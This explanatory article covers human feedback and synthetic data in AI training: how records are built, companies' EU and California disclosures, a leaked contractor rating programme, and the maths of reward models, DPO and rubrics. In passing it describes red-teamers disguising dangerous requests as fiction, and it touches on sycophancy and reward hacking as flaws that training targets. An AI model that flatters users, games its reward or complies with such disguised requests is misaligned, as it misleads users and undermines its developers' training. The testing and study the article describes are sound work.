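# Human feedback as non-synthetic training data for AI, and its limits

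## What makes training data human or synthetic?

Human feedback consists of people's judgements about an AI model's outputs, which developers use to train the model further. It is one kind of human data, which is training material whose content or label came from a person, such as a forum post from 2009 or a lawyer's correction to a chatbot's draft contract. Synthetic data is training material that AI models generated, wholly or partly. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on both, and a single training example often contains some of each.

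Developers train an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a language model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The training software compares each prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable next time. Nobody needs to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the pretraining data as trillions of words of human text from the internet. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text across all stages. Not all training text is written by humans, though. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" alongside public web pages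 and other datasets.

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions in the same style, since web pages contain both. Post-training covers the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

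Post-training data takes a few standard forms. A demonstration is an example answer that the model learns to imitate. A preference comparison records which of two or more answers to the same prompt (the text someone gives the model) a judge preferred. Comparisons are appealing largely because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on post-training. If all the answers are wrong, the comparison shows only which was least wrong, so the preferred answer isn't necessarily right.

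A rubric lists the criteria for one task, and a grader, often another model, checks answers against them. Lambert's lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* includes one for a prompt about five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The answer must include exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and engaging language is a softer criterion. A verifiable reward instead depends on a check that needs no grader's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final number matches the correct one.

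### Definitions that disagree

In the same lecture, Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data "generated in some part from another AI model", and adds that this is very broad. The definition covers even ordinary preference comparisons, the standard example of human feedback, because a model wrote both answers and the person contributed only the choice between them, perhaps with a sentence of explanation.

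In practice, Lambert and the field classify preference data as human or synthetic by whether a person or a model supplied the label. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert calls UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers, the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. Models also write the answers in most "human" preference datasets, so the answers can't be what makes UltraFeedback synthetic.

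The *Definitions* appendix to Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, drops "in some part" and defines synthetic data as the output of another AI system. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines it as data that a language model generates and that developers then use to train "that (or another)" model. Including the same model matters because developers often want feedback on answers from the model they are training. Read literally, Lambert's "another" would exclude those answers, though he presumably doesn't intend that.

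Legal texts also differ on what counts as synthetic data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is the form on which developers of general-purpose models must describe their training data under the EU's AI Act. Its section on synthetic data covers training directly on another model's outputs, including AI feedback, but leaves out the use of AI to clean or enrich data, such as model-written descriptions of images. Datasets that a developer pays people to label go under "other sources". California's disclosure law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition doesn't require an AI model, so a simple script that shuffles the entries in a customer table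 might qualify. It is much less clear what the seed data would be when a chatbot answers a question.

Companies' filings under the EU template show that one category per dataset conveys little. OpenAI lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in one section and work by vendors and "experienced professionals" in another. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data among the types of text, but its entry under "other sources" lists only physical texts that the company acquired. Anthropic pays crowd workers to select preferences, according to the system card, and their choices may be among the private datasets from third parties. The summary doesn't make clear whether they are, or who wrote the answers those workers chose between.

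### One record, part by part

Asking where each part of a record came from is more informative than asking about the record as a whole. In most cases, the relevant parts are the prompt, the answer, the label (the verdict on the answer) and the criteria behind the verdict.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 preference comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA and documented how they made them. Each comparison began with a prompt from a real user. The team took prompts for general and scientific questions from WildChat-1M, a collection of about a million chatbot conversations, and prompts for code and for languages other than English from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered. Two models from a pool of 17 then each wrote an answer.

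In longer conversations, the team replaced the assistant's earlier replies with new versions written by its own pool of models, because it wanted no ChatGPT text anywhere in the data. It kept the user's follow-up messages. A record can therefore show a person responding to text they never read, even though that person wrote every word of the response.

Three to five annotators then scored each pair independently, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also reject both answers. Each wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. They worked from the team's written guidelines, which for code included checking whether a snippet had enough comments. They could search the web but not use language-model tools, though no one can tell from the finished record whether they obeyed this rule.

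Even the final label is calculated from several people's scores rather than taken directly from one person. The team averaged the three scores that agreed best and rounded the result. For example, if four annotators gave −2, −2, −1 and 3, the team would drop the 3, average the others to get about −1.67, and round that to −2. If the three closest scores had differed by more than two points, the team would have discarded the record.

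Most of the text in this data is machine-written. The answers average about 1,700 characters each, and the human label is a single number. But counting words is a poor way to measure what people contributed, because a reward model, which learns to score answers, needs that number to learn which of the two answers should score higher.

The same four questions sort the other common kinds of record:

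| Record | Prompt | Answer or text | Label | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | None | A person, a model or both; often unknown | None | None |
| Demonstration | A person or a model | A person or a stronger model | None | Instructions to the writer |
| Preference comparison | Usually a user or an annotator | One or more models | An annotator | The developer's guidelines |
| Rubric-graded task | A person or a model | The model in training | Often a judge model | An expert or a model |
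| Thumbs-up | The user | The deployed model | The user | Whatever the user cares about |

Web text is the least certain category, because calling a given page "human" is often a presumption. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting model output in training corpora, assumes the conditions curators actually face. Documents arrive without generation logs or labels of origin, and an unknown fraction came from models, some of which may themselves have been trained on model output.

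When a user gives an AI's answer a thumbs-up, both the question and the rating come from a human. Anthropic states that it may train on chats for which users send feedback through the thumbs buttons. The rating is hard to interpret, though, because the user saw only one answer, had no stated standard to judge it by, and may have liked the facts, the tone or being agreed with.

### Hard cases

*HelpSteer3* (2025), a companion dataset, contains model answers that people edited. One group of annotators commented on how helpful each answer was, and a separate group then revised the answers based on those comments. The part-by-part method is harder to apply here because each edited answer mixes human and model writing. If the developer keeps the original draft, comparing the two versions shows what the editor changed. The unchanged sentences also carry some human information, but it is weaker,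 because the editor may have approved them or may have stopped paying attention. If the developer stores only the final text, it looks the same as a demonstration that someone wrote from scratch.

Definitions disagree about the reverse case, in which a model rewrites a person's text. The RLHF Book counts rewriting as synthetic. The European Commission exempts cleaning and enriching, but it isn't obvious where either of those ends. An undated glossary entry, *Synthetic Data*, describes AI labs turning messy web pages into textbook-style passages for pretraining. The claims in such a passage came from a person and the wording from a model. The wording matters for the concern, raised in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, that generated text converges on typical patterns, while the source of the claims matters for fact-checking.

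In AI training, a constitution is a set of principles that people write for a model to apply. In the early version of Anthropic's method, as Lambert describes it, a model revised its own answers against a principle, such as whether the answer is truthful. A model also used the principles to pick the better of two answers. Models produced both the answers and the labels, and people supplied the criteria. One short document therefore affects a great many labels, but the model determines what "truthful" requires in each case. The Commission categorizes AI feedback as synthetic, which seems right for the labels, but the category obscures the human-written principles behind them.

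An expert may write a rubric, or a developer may write a standing instruction that a model follows to produce a new rubric for each question. Lambert reproduces such an instruction, which asks for 7 to 20 weighted items per science question. Every language model learned from human text, so all training data would be human if distant origins counted, while nearly all post-training data would be synthetic if any contact with a model counted. A workable rule considers only who or what wrote each part of the record. Under this rule, a criterion is human if a person wrote the criterion itself, not just the instruction that led a model to produce it.

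When an engineer writes tests for a function and a model writes the function, the criteria are human and the answer is the model's, but the label, pass or fail, comes from a computer running the tests. Calling that label synthetic would group it with a chatbot's guess about whether the code works, which is much weaker evidence. The tests can still be faulty. If the engineer forgot to check empty input, a function that crashes on empty input will pass. The record can also contain nothing written by a person, as in the setup that *Synthetic Data* sketches, where developers generate a broken codebase and reward a model for getting the tests to pass.

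In an odder example from Lambert, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that condition. The developer files both poems under the first prompt and labels the one that obeys it "chosen". The pair has the format of a preference comparison and works as one in training, but no one expressed a preference, and the "chosen" label comes from how the developer built the pair. Lambert classes it as synthetic preference data.

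### Three meanings of "non-synthetic"

"Non-synthetic" sometimes refers to text that people wrote, such as novels, forum posts, expert demonstrations and users' questions. This text contains knowledge, habits of language and a record of what people want to ask. A model can imitate all of it, and readers may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a person or a model wrote it.

Human data can also mean judgements people made, regardless of who wrote the text they were judging. HelpSteer3-Preference is a human dataset in this sense. Wang and colleagues point out that automatic rules can check answers in mathematics or competitive programming, but not the creativity, pace or plot of a story. Readers' preferences come close to settling which story readers enjoy more, but an annotator's preference is only a clue to whether a proof holds, because the annotator may prefer a wrong proof that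 sounds confident.

Non-synthetic data can also include results from the world outside the model, such as a test run, a proof checker's verdict or a laboratory measurement. No person needs to be present when the result arrives. The European Commission's examples of what datasets may contain include machine-generated data from the Internet of Things, meaning networked sensors and devices. A thermometer reading in a training set is non-synthetic because no AI model made it up, even though it is neither a person's writing nor a person's judgement.

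Even when a model writes a programming task, the solution and the tests, running the tests can reveal the model's errors. Success with verifiable rewards in mathematics or code is therefore evidence that models can improve there without a new human judgement on each answer, but not that they can improve without any outside information. Anyone who argues that models "need human data" has to specify whether they mean that models need human judgement on each answer or that they need some information from outside themselves.

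## Where do people enter the training of current models?

Most of the people whose words train a language model contributed without meaning to. They wrote web pages, books and code, which developers later collected for pretraining. Fewer people contribute to post-training. They are users whose conversations the developer keeps, annotators it pays, and its own employees.

In its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) writes that the early stages of training give a model broad knowledge but "do not specify how the model should behave". Microsoft therefore adds reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-scoring kinds more likely. At this stage, MAI-Thinking-1 learns from feedback on particular tasks and learns to follow human preference and safety signals.

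Companies' documents from 2026 show which groups take part and outline what they do, but companies reveal very little about how much each group contributes.

### Users, staff and paid workers

The EU form has two questions about users: whether the developer trained the model on people's interactions with that same model, and whether it trained the model on data from its other products and services. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, and named ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, as examples of the products. The first answer means less than it may seem to, because OpenAI dated the form 2 September 2026, a day before it released the model in the EU, when the public had hardly had a chance to talk to Astra. Conversations that people had with Astra's predecessors in ChatGPT come under the second question.

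Anthropic answered yes to both questions for Claude Opus 5, although it too had completed the form by release day. It may be counting its own staff, since it says it may train on data from employees' use of internal model versions. An engineer who asks an unreleased Claude to fix a bug and rejects the first attempt generates much the same data as a customer would after release. Or the two companies may read the question differently, since it is unclear whether an unfinished version counts as "the AI model".

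According to OpenAI's filing, professionals helped create data that represents "real-world knowledge work". Anthropic mentions its crowd workers in its *System Card* (2026), but not in its EU filing. The *System Card* lists three jobs for them: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The last two could serve mainly to test the model, although Anthropic writes that all three help to improve its models.

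The entries on synthetic data also give some information about human data. OpenAI uses internal and third-party models to generate examples in fields, languages, tasks and formats where specialised training data is comparatively scarce. It therefore uses models partly because people haven't written enough of the material it wants, and the professionals it hires probably fill some of the same gaps. Anthropic lists speech-to-text models among the sources of its synthetic data. A lecture transcript is almost entirely the speaker's own words, so the "synthetic" entry includes some human expression. The web entries, in turn, very likely include text written by models. OpenAI gives its crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, which includes about three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

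Less information is available about Google's newest models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its technical summaries, includes a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. But Gemini 4 is not in any of the lists kept by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that collects the EU filings and records which ones it couldn't find, though a filing may still exist. The nearest equivalent is Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, from the first model of November 2025 to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In it, Google reports using human-preference data in post-training, chats with its Gemini apps, and datasets obtained in the course of business or "directly from its workforce".

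That last phrase could refer to employees who rate answers, to documents they wrote for other purposes, or to both. Google uses the same words to describe the post-training data for Gemma 4, one of its open models. The AI Accountability Lab found only minimal differences between the two filings, so the filings are better evidence of Google's general practice than of what went into either model.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
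|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Feedback, plus chats and coding sessions that users allow | Data from Google products, including Gemini chats |
| Employees | People at OpenAI create data | Use of internal model versions | Data from the workforce |
| Outside workers | Vendors and experienced professionals | Crowd workers | Not specified |
| Named sources of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6; internal and third-party models | Language, vision-language and speech-to-text models, some unreleased | Gemini 3 models; possibly internal ones |
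| Human share of the data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's disclosures seem to have changed little with its later models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card from November, Mowshowitz (2026) titles the section on training "The Usual Model Training Summary".

### The jobs

"Create data" and "preference selection" are vague terms for several different jobs. People who compare answers write the least, giving a score and often a sentence or two of explanation, as in HelpSteer3-Preference.

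Other annotators write the prompt, the ideal answer, or both. A tax accountant might write a question like one a client once asked, keeping the confusing details, and then answer it as they would for a colleague. The question itself is valuable because developers tend to invent tidier ones. The answer becomes a demonstration for the model to imitate. This work is slow, and if the accountant misunderstands a rule, the model will learn the mistake.

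The same accountant could write a rubric instead. It might require the answer to apply the right year's threshold, point out that the client never said where they live, and avoid inventing a deduction. A grading model can then apply these criteria to thousands of attempts, so an hour spent writing the rubric has far more effect than an hour spent grading answers. But if the accountant leaves out an important criterion, it is missing from thousands of grades.

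Agents need practice tasks, often called environments, which combine a starting situation, some tools and a way to check the result. An accountant, for example, could supply a folder of invoices in which two are duplicates, a spreadsheet program and the correct total. The model works through the folder repeatedly with no one watching, and a short program compares its total with the accountant's. The accountant contributes the choice of problem, the answer key and knowledge of how invoices go wrong in real offices.

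Adversarial testers try to make a model misbehave, for example by presenting a dangerous request as a scene in a novel. A successful attack shows the developer a weakness. The exchange becomes training data once someone labels the model's answer as bad or pairs it with a better one.

Companies recruit different people for different jobs. Anthropic mentions crowd workers, OpenAI emphasises its contributors' professional experience, and vendors such as Mercor specialise in recruiting lawyers, doctors and other experts. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its professionals wrote demonstrations, rubrics or practice tasks. This matters because a thousand demonstrations give a model a thousand answers to imitate, while a thousand practice tasks could generate millions of scored attempts.

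### Project Lily

The most detailed public account of this work at a leading developer comes from a leak. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, drew on instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real user prompts. It reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations, sometimes in full, and judge how the chatbot should have replied. This work is separate from the reviews OpenAI carries out when it detects a user planning to hurt someone.

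A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what they believe the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT generated. According to one guide, answers should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Sometimes the contractor also sees a "user memories summary", which describes what the user has done with the chatbot before and can include where the user lives.

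In the resulting record, a user wrote the prompt, a model wrote the answers, a contractor supplied the ratings and critiques, and OpenAI set the criteria. On the EU form, parts of the record could belong under user data, synthetic data and "other sources". Because the form lists these categories separately, someone reading OpenAI's three entries would be unlikely to guess that a single training example might draw on all of them. Developers call this kind of training, in which people repeatedly judge or correct the model, human-in-the-loop.

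The second stage, the summary of what the user wants, exists because the contractor giving the verdict didn't ask the question and has to guess the user's intent. Someone who writes "is this rash normal?" may want a diagnosis, reassurance or a reason not to see a doctor. Two careful contractors could disagree about which, and neither can check with the user.

According to the documents that Cox saw, the aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and discouraging it from presenting itself as human. There is still a good reason to ask an outsider to correct flattery, since users may enjoy it and press the thumbs-up, while a contractor has no stake in hearing a user's business plan praised. The leaked instructions don't show whether contractors are in fact better at resisting flattery.

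The arrangement also exposes private material. The dashboard leaves out usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that a version of its Privacy Filter model removes personal information before contractors see a conversation. OpenAI concedes that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and the guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information. Some users ask ChatGPT in their prompts to keep the contents to itself, so at least some didn't expect a human reader.

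Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models, though this doesn't show that its programme is similar in size or method. In *Project Lily*, a German commentary on the investigation, Cornelißen (2026) points out that no one hacked anything and no access control failed. Human rating of model answers is a standard part of training. Cornelißen sees the scale and the use of real users' chats as new.

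### What users supply, and on what terms

Users contribute to training even when no contractor reads their chats. A choice between two answers is more informative than a thumbs-up on a single one, and the user, unlike a contractor, knows what they wanted. A correction such as "No, I meant the 2024 figures" can be even better because it identifies the mistake and most of the fix, but a person or a model has to find it in the conversation before it can serve as feedback.

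A whole conversation shows what people ask for and how they phrase it, but it is ambiguous evidence of whether the answers were good. A user who leaves after one reply may have got what they needed or given up. Coding sessions are often clearer, since they can record whether the user kept the model's change and whether the program then ran. Whether the program ran is evidence from the computer rather than a person's opinion.

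Anthropic is the most specific of the three companies about which contributions it may use: feedback through the thumbs-up, thumbs-down and other buttons, bug reports, chats and coding sessions. OpenAI refers only to "interactions", which could mean that a user's correction becomes a training label or that OpenAI keeps only the original question and has someone else judge new answers to it, as in Project Lily.

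The terms of consent differ too. OpenAI may train on individuals' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex unless their privacy settings or requests prevent it, so users have to opt out. Anthropic says users can send explicit feedback or "otherwise" choose to allow the use of their data. How free that choice is depends on how the setting appears on screen, which Anthropic does not describe in the filing.

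Google writes that it relies on user consent "where legally required", which implies that in some places it doesn't ask. ConductAtlas' *AI Model Training Using Conversation Data*, a third-party analysis of Google's privacy notice, reports that Google may train on conversations when the Gemini Apps Activity setting is on, and that this setting is on by default for most users. Defaults strongly affect who ends up in the data because many people never change them. The setting also gives no control to people whom users discuss, such as a friend whose illness a user describes to a chatbot.

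OpenAI mentions "individuals" and not businesses. If it leaves out conversations from company accounts, it would miss much of the real knowledge work, which would help explain why it pays professionals to create examples.

### What the law requires

The duty to fill in the EU form comes from Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

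The form's main purpose is to help people enforce their rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as the example of a party with a legitimate interest, and the form reflects that priority. Many of its questions concern crawlers, licences and opt-out signals, but it has no section for human work on the model, only the catch-all "other sources".

Compliance was slow. In January 2026 an exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, some were so hard to find that the researchers came across them almost by accident. The lab has since found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online table that it keeps updating. The table also lists 46 models whose summaries the lab believes are mandatory but couldn't locate.

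The lab gives each summary two grades, from A+ to F. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
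| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

These grades are only loosely related to how open a company is about human feedback. Of the 242 items that Blankvoort and colleagues check, 46 concern scraped data, 14 concern user data, and 28 cover synthetic data and "other sources" together. A developer could describe its annotators in detail and raise its grade very little. Outside graders also can't compare a summary with the training data, so a confident false statement might earn a good grade. Still, the high marks for Pleias and Apertus show that a developer can fill in the form much more fully than the largest companies do.

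California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the 12 kinds of information that the law requires developers to disclose about systems released since January 2022. These include the types of labels and the number of data points, which developers may give as a broad range. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they can simply answer "yes" without giving details.

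OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few paragraphs. It mentions information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", adds one sentence on synthetic data, and gives no quantities for either. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named specific datasets in its first disclosure, according to Goodwin. The law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't specify how detailed it must be. xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets.

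The trade-secret argument has some merit for a list of datasets, which competitors could use to copy a training strategy. It is weaker for a rough overall share of human and synthetic data, from which competitors could learn something about strategy but not which data to buy or how to use it.

### The missing proportions

None of the three companies states what fraction of its training data is human, in total or at any stage. On the EU form, developers report the total amount of data in each medium by choosing from very wide bands. OpenAI and Anthropic both tick the top band for text, which starts at 10 trillion tokens. A developer's answer to that part of the form would be the same whether it had ten thousand human comparisons or a hundred million.

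Other attempts to get answers have fared no better. For its *Google Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores developers' openness, asked Google how it acquires its data. Google replied that it uses "most of these industry methods", and the centre gave it zero for that item.

Synthetic data makes the gap harder for outsiders to fill. OpenAI generated some of Astra's data with GPT-5.6, whose behaviour depended on earlier human feedback, so some of Astra's human input is indirect. Anyone trying to trace it would also need the filings for the older models. The AI Accountability Lab found a filing for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for two other versions, Terra and Sol.

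Even an accurate percentage of human data could mislead if it counted tokens. All the answers in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference total about 138 million characters, or very roughly 34 million tokens. They would make up about one part in 300,000 of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, and the human labels would make up far less. It would be more useful to know how many judgements people made and what share of post-training scores came from people, reward models, AI judges or automatic checks.

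NVIDIA's dataset, which anyone can trace part by part, shows that a developer can publish much more than OpenAI has about its ratings from Project Lily. An outsider who suspects that NVIDIA's annotators favoured long answers can check the data, but has to rely on leaked guides to study OpenAI's ratings.

But an open dataset can't replace the private ones. NVIDIA's team took its prompts from public collections of chats, while OpenAI can use what people asked ChatGPT last month and have contractors judge its latest model's replies. Publishing one dataset is also much easier than documenting everything that went into a model. For its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, NVIDIA received a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, better than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did but well short of the top.

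## How does a human judgement change a model?

A contractor's feedback changes a chatbot only when training software uses it to adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers). The method depends on whether the contractor wrote an answer, chose between two answers or listed the criteria for a good one.

The classic method comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations, then trained a reward model on comparisons, and finally trained the assistant to get high scores from that reward model. Developers have since changed or skipped some of these steps, but the newer methods are easiest to understand as variations on this one.

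### Imitating demonstrations

Training on a demonstration works much like pretraining, with the annotator's answer as the text to predict. One difference is that errors in predicting the prompt don't count, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. Meta trained its open model Llama 2 this way, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, going through them 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen. People's ratings of its answers still improved with further passes, apparently because predicting an annotator's exact words is a different skill from writing answers that people like.

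Demonstrations also give no example of what to avoid, and they lose value as the model improves. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Its team compared 180 of the human answers with the model's and was surprised to find that the model's were often about as good, so the team moved more of the annotators' effort to comparisons.

### Turning choices into scores

A language model can't imitate a choice between two answers the way it imitates text, so developers usually first train a reward model on many such choices. They take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single score. Meta started from its chat model so that the reward model would have the same information. A reward model with less information might give made-up facts high scores because it couldn't identify them as false.

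Annotators never specify what the score should be. The software therefore needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model, the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

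The logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that a person prefers the first. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, which gives the first answer a 73% chance.

Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns something to maximise into a loss to minimise. The loss for one comparison is then:

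loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator prefers the answer that scored 1.2, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator prefers the other. The software pushes on the two scores in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the software pushes nearly three times as hard after the unlikely choice as after the likely one.

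Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to both would make no difference, and a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, which gave each score a reference point.

Bradley–Terry also puts all answers on one scale, so it can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A gap of 1 between the scores of A and B fits equally well whether everyone wavers, choosing A 73% of the time, or 73% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

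OpenAI got more comparisons from each contractor by having them rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled the pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted (it memorised the examples instead of learning a general pattern) after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together fixed the problem.

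Meta instead had annotators rate how much better the chosen answer was on a four-step scale, and subtracted a margin from the score gap before calculating the loss, with larger margins for larger differences. With a margin of 1, for example, a gap of 1 counts as zero, and the loss is 0.69 instead of 0.31. The software therefore keeps pushing the scores apart when annotators saw a large difference. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the annotator in 81% of helpfulness pairs with a "significantly better" answer, but in only 55% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure.

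### Training the assistant on the scores

The assistant then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores its answers. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts with no human labels for this stage. Because the reward model bases its scores on the contractors' past choices, a limited number of judgements can influence training on many answers that no person has read.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is typically the one that imitated demonstrations:

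training reward = score − β × log(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If the assistant has become four times as likely to give an answer as it was at the start, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. The average of this logarithm over the assistant's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

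The penalty keeps the assistant near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate. It also discourages the assistant from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. For any fixed set of scores, mathematicians can write down exactly which assistant would earn the most after the penalty:

best probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the results must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, a β of 0.5 makes the better answer exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The probabilities move from 50% each to about 88% and 12%. With a β of 5, they move only to 55% and 45%.

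The starting probability matters as much as the reward. If the better answer had begun at 1% and the worse one at 99%, the same gap in reward would raise the better answer only to about 7%. An answer the starting model would never give stays at zero probability, whatever its score. In this formula, feedback changes how often the model does things it could already do, which is one reason developers still want good demonstrations first.

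Training only approaches this optimum, because the software can't list every possible answer and has to sample some and adjust. Typical values of β can look very small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, reports 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit. These values don't transfer between projects, because β only has meaning relative to the scale of the scores.

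OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT. Its contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training also made the model worse at some standard language tests, but the team greatly reduced this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the final stage.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims at the same optimum with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula above to recover the reward from the probabilities:

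reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is very expensive to calculate because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with β times each log ratio in place of the score:

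loss = −log logistic(β × [log ratio of chosen − log ratio of rejected])

The two routes agree in the earlier example. When the assistant's probabilities for the two answers move from 50% each to 88% and 12%, the log ratios are about 0.57 and −1.43. These differ by 2, and multiplying by a β of 0.5 gives 1, the original gap in reward. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model, and the software can adjust them directly from the comparisons.

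Each DPO update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO matched or beat the standard method in their tests of summarisation and dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

DPO was much easier for small teams to run, because the assistant doesn't have to generate new answers during training. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6*, people didn't find the right data and settings until about autumn 2023, after which open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made DPO popular. Without new answers, though, basic DPO learns only from the pairs that annotators have already compared, while a separate reward model can score whatever the assistant writes next.

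### Rubrics

Rubrics are a second route from human judgement to a training score. Suppose a user with high blood pressure asks whether they can take ibuprofen, and a pharmacist has written a rubric with four weighted criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge model's verdict | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Asks which other medicines the user takes | +3 | Not met | 0 |
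| Suggests checking with a pharmacist | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Claims that ibuprofen is safe for everyone | −5 | Not met | 5 |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a common formula for the score. An answer earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids. The software then divides the sum by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. Here the score is 12 out of 15, or 0.80. Adding the false claim about safety would reduce it to 0.47. A blank answer would get 0.33, because it also avoids the false claim.

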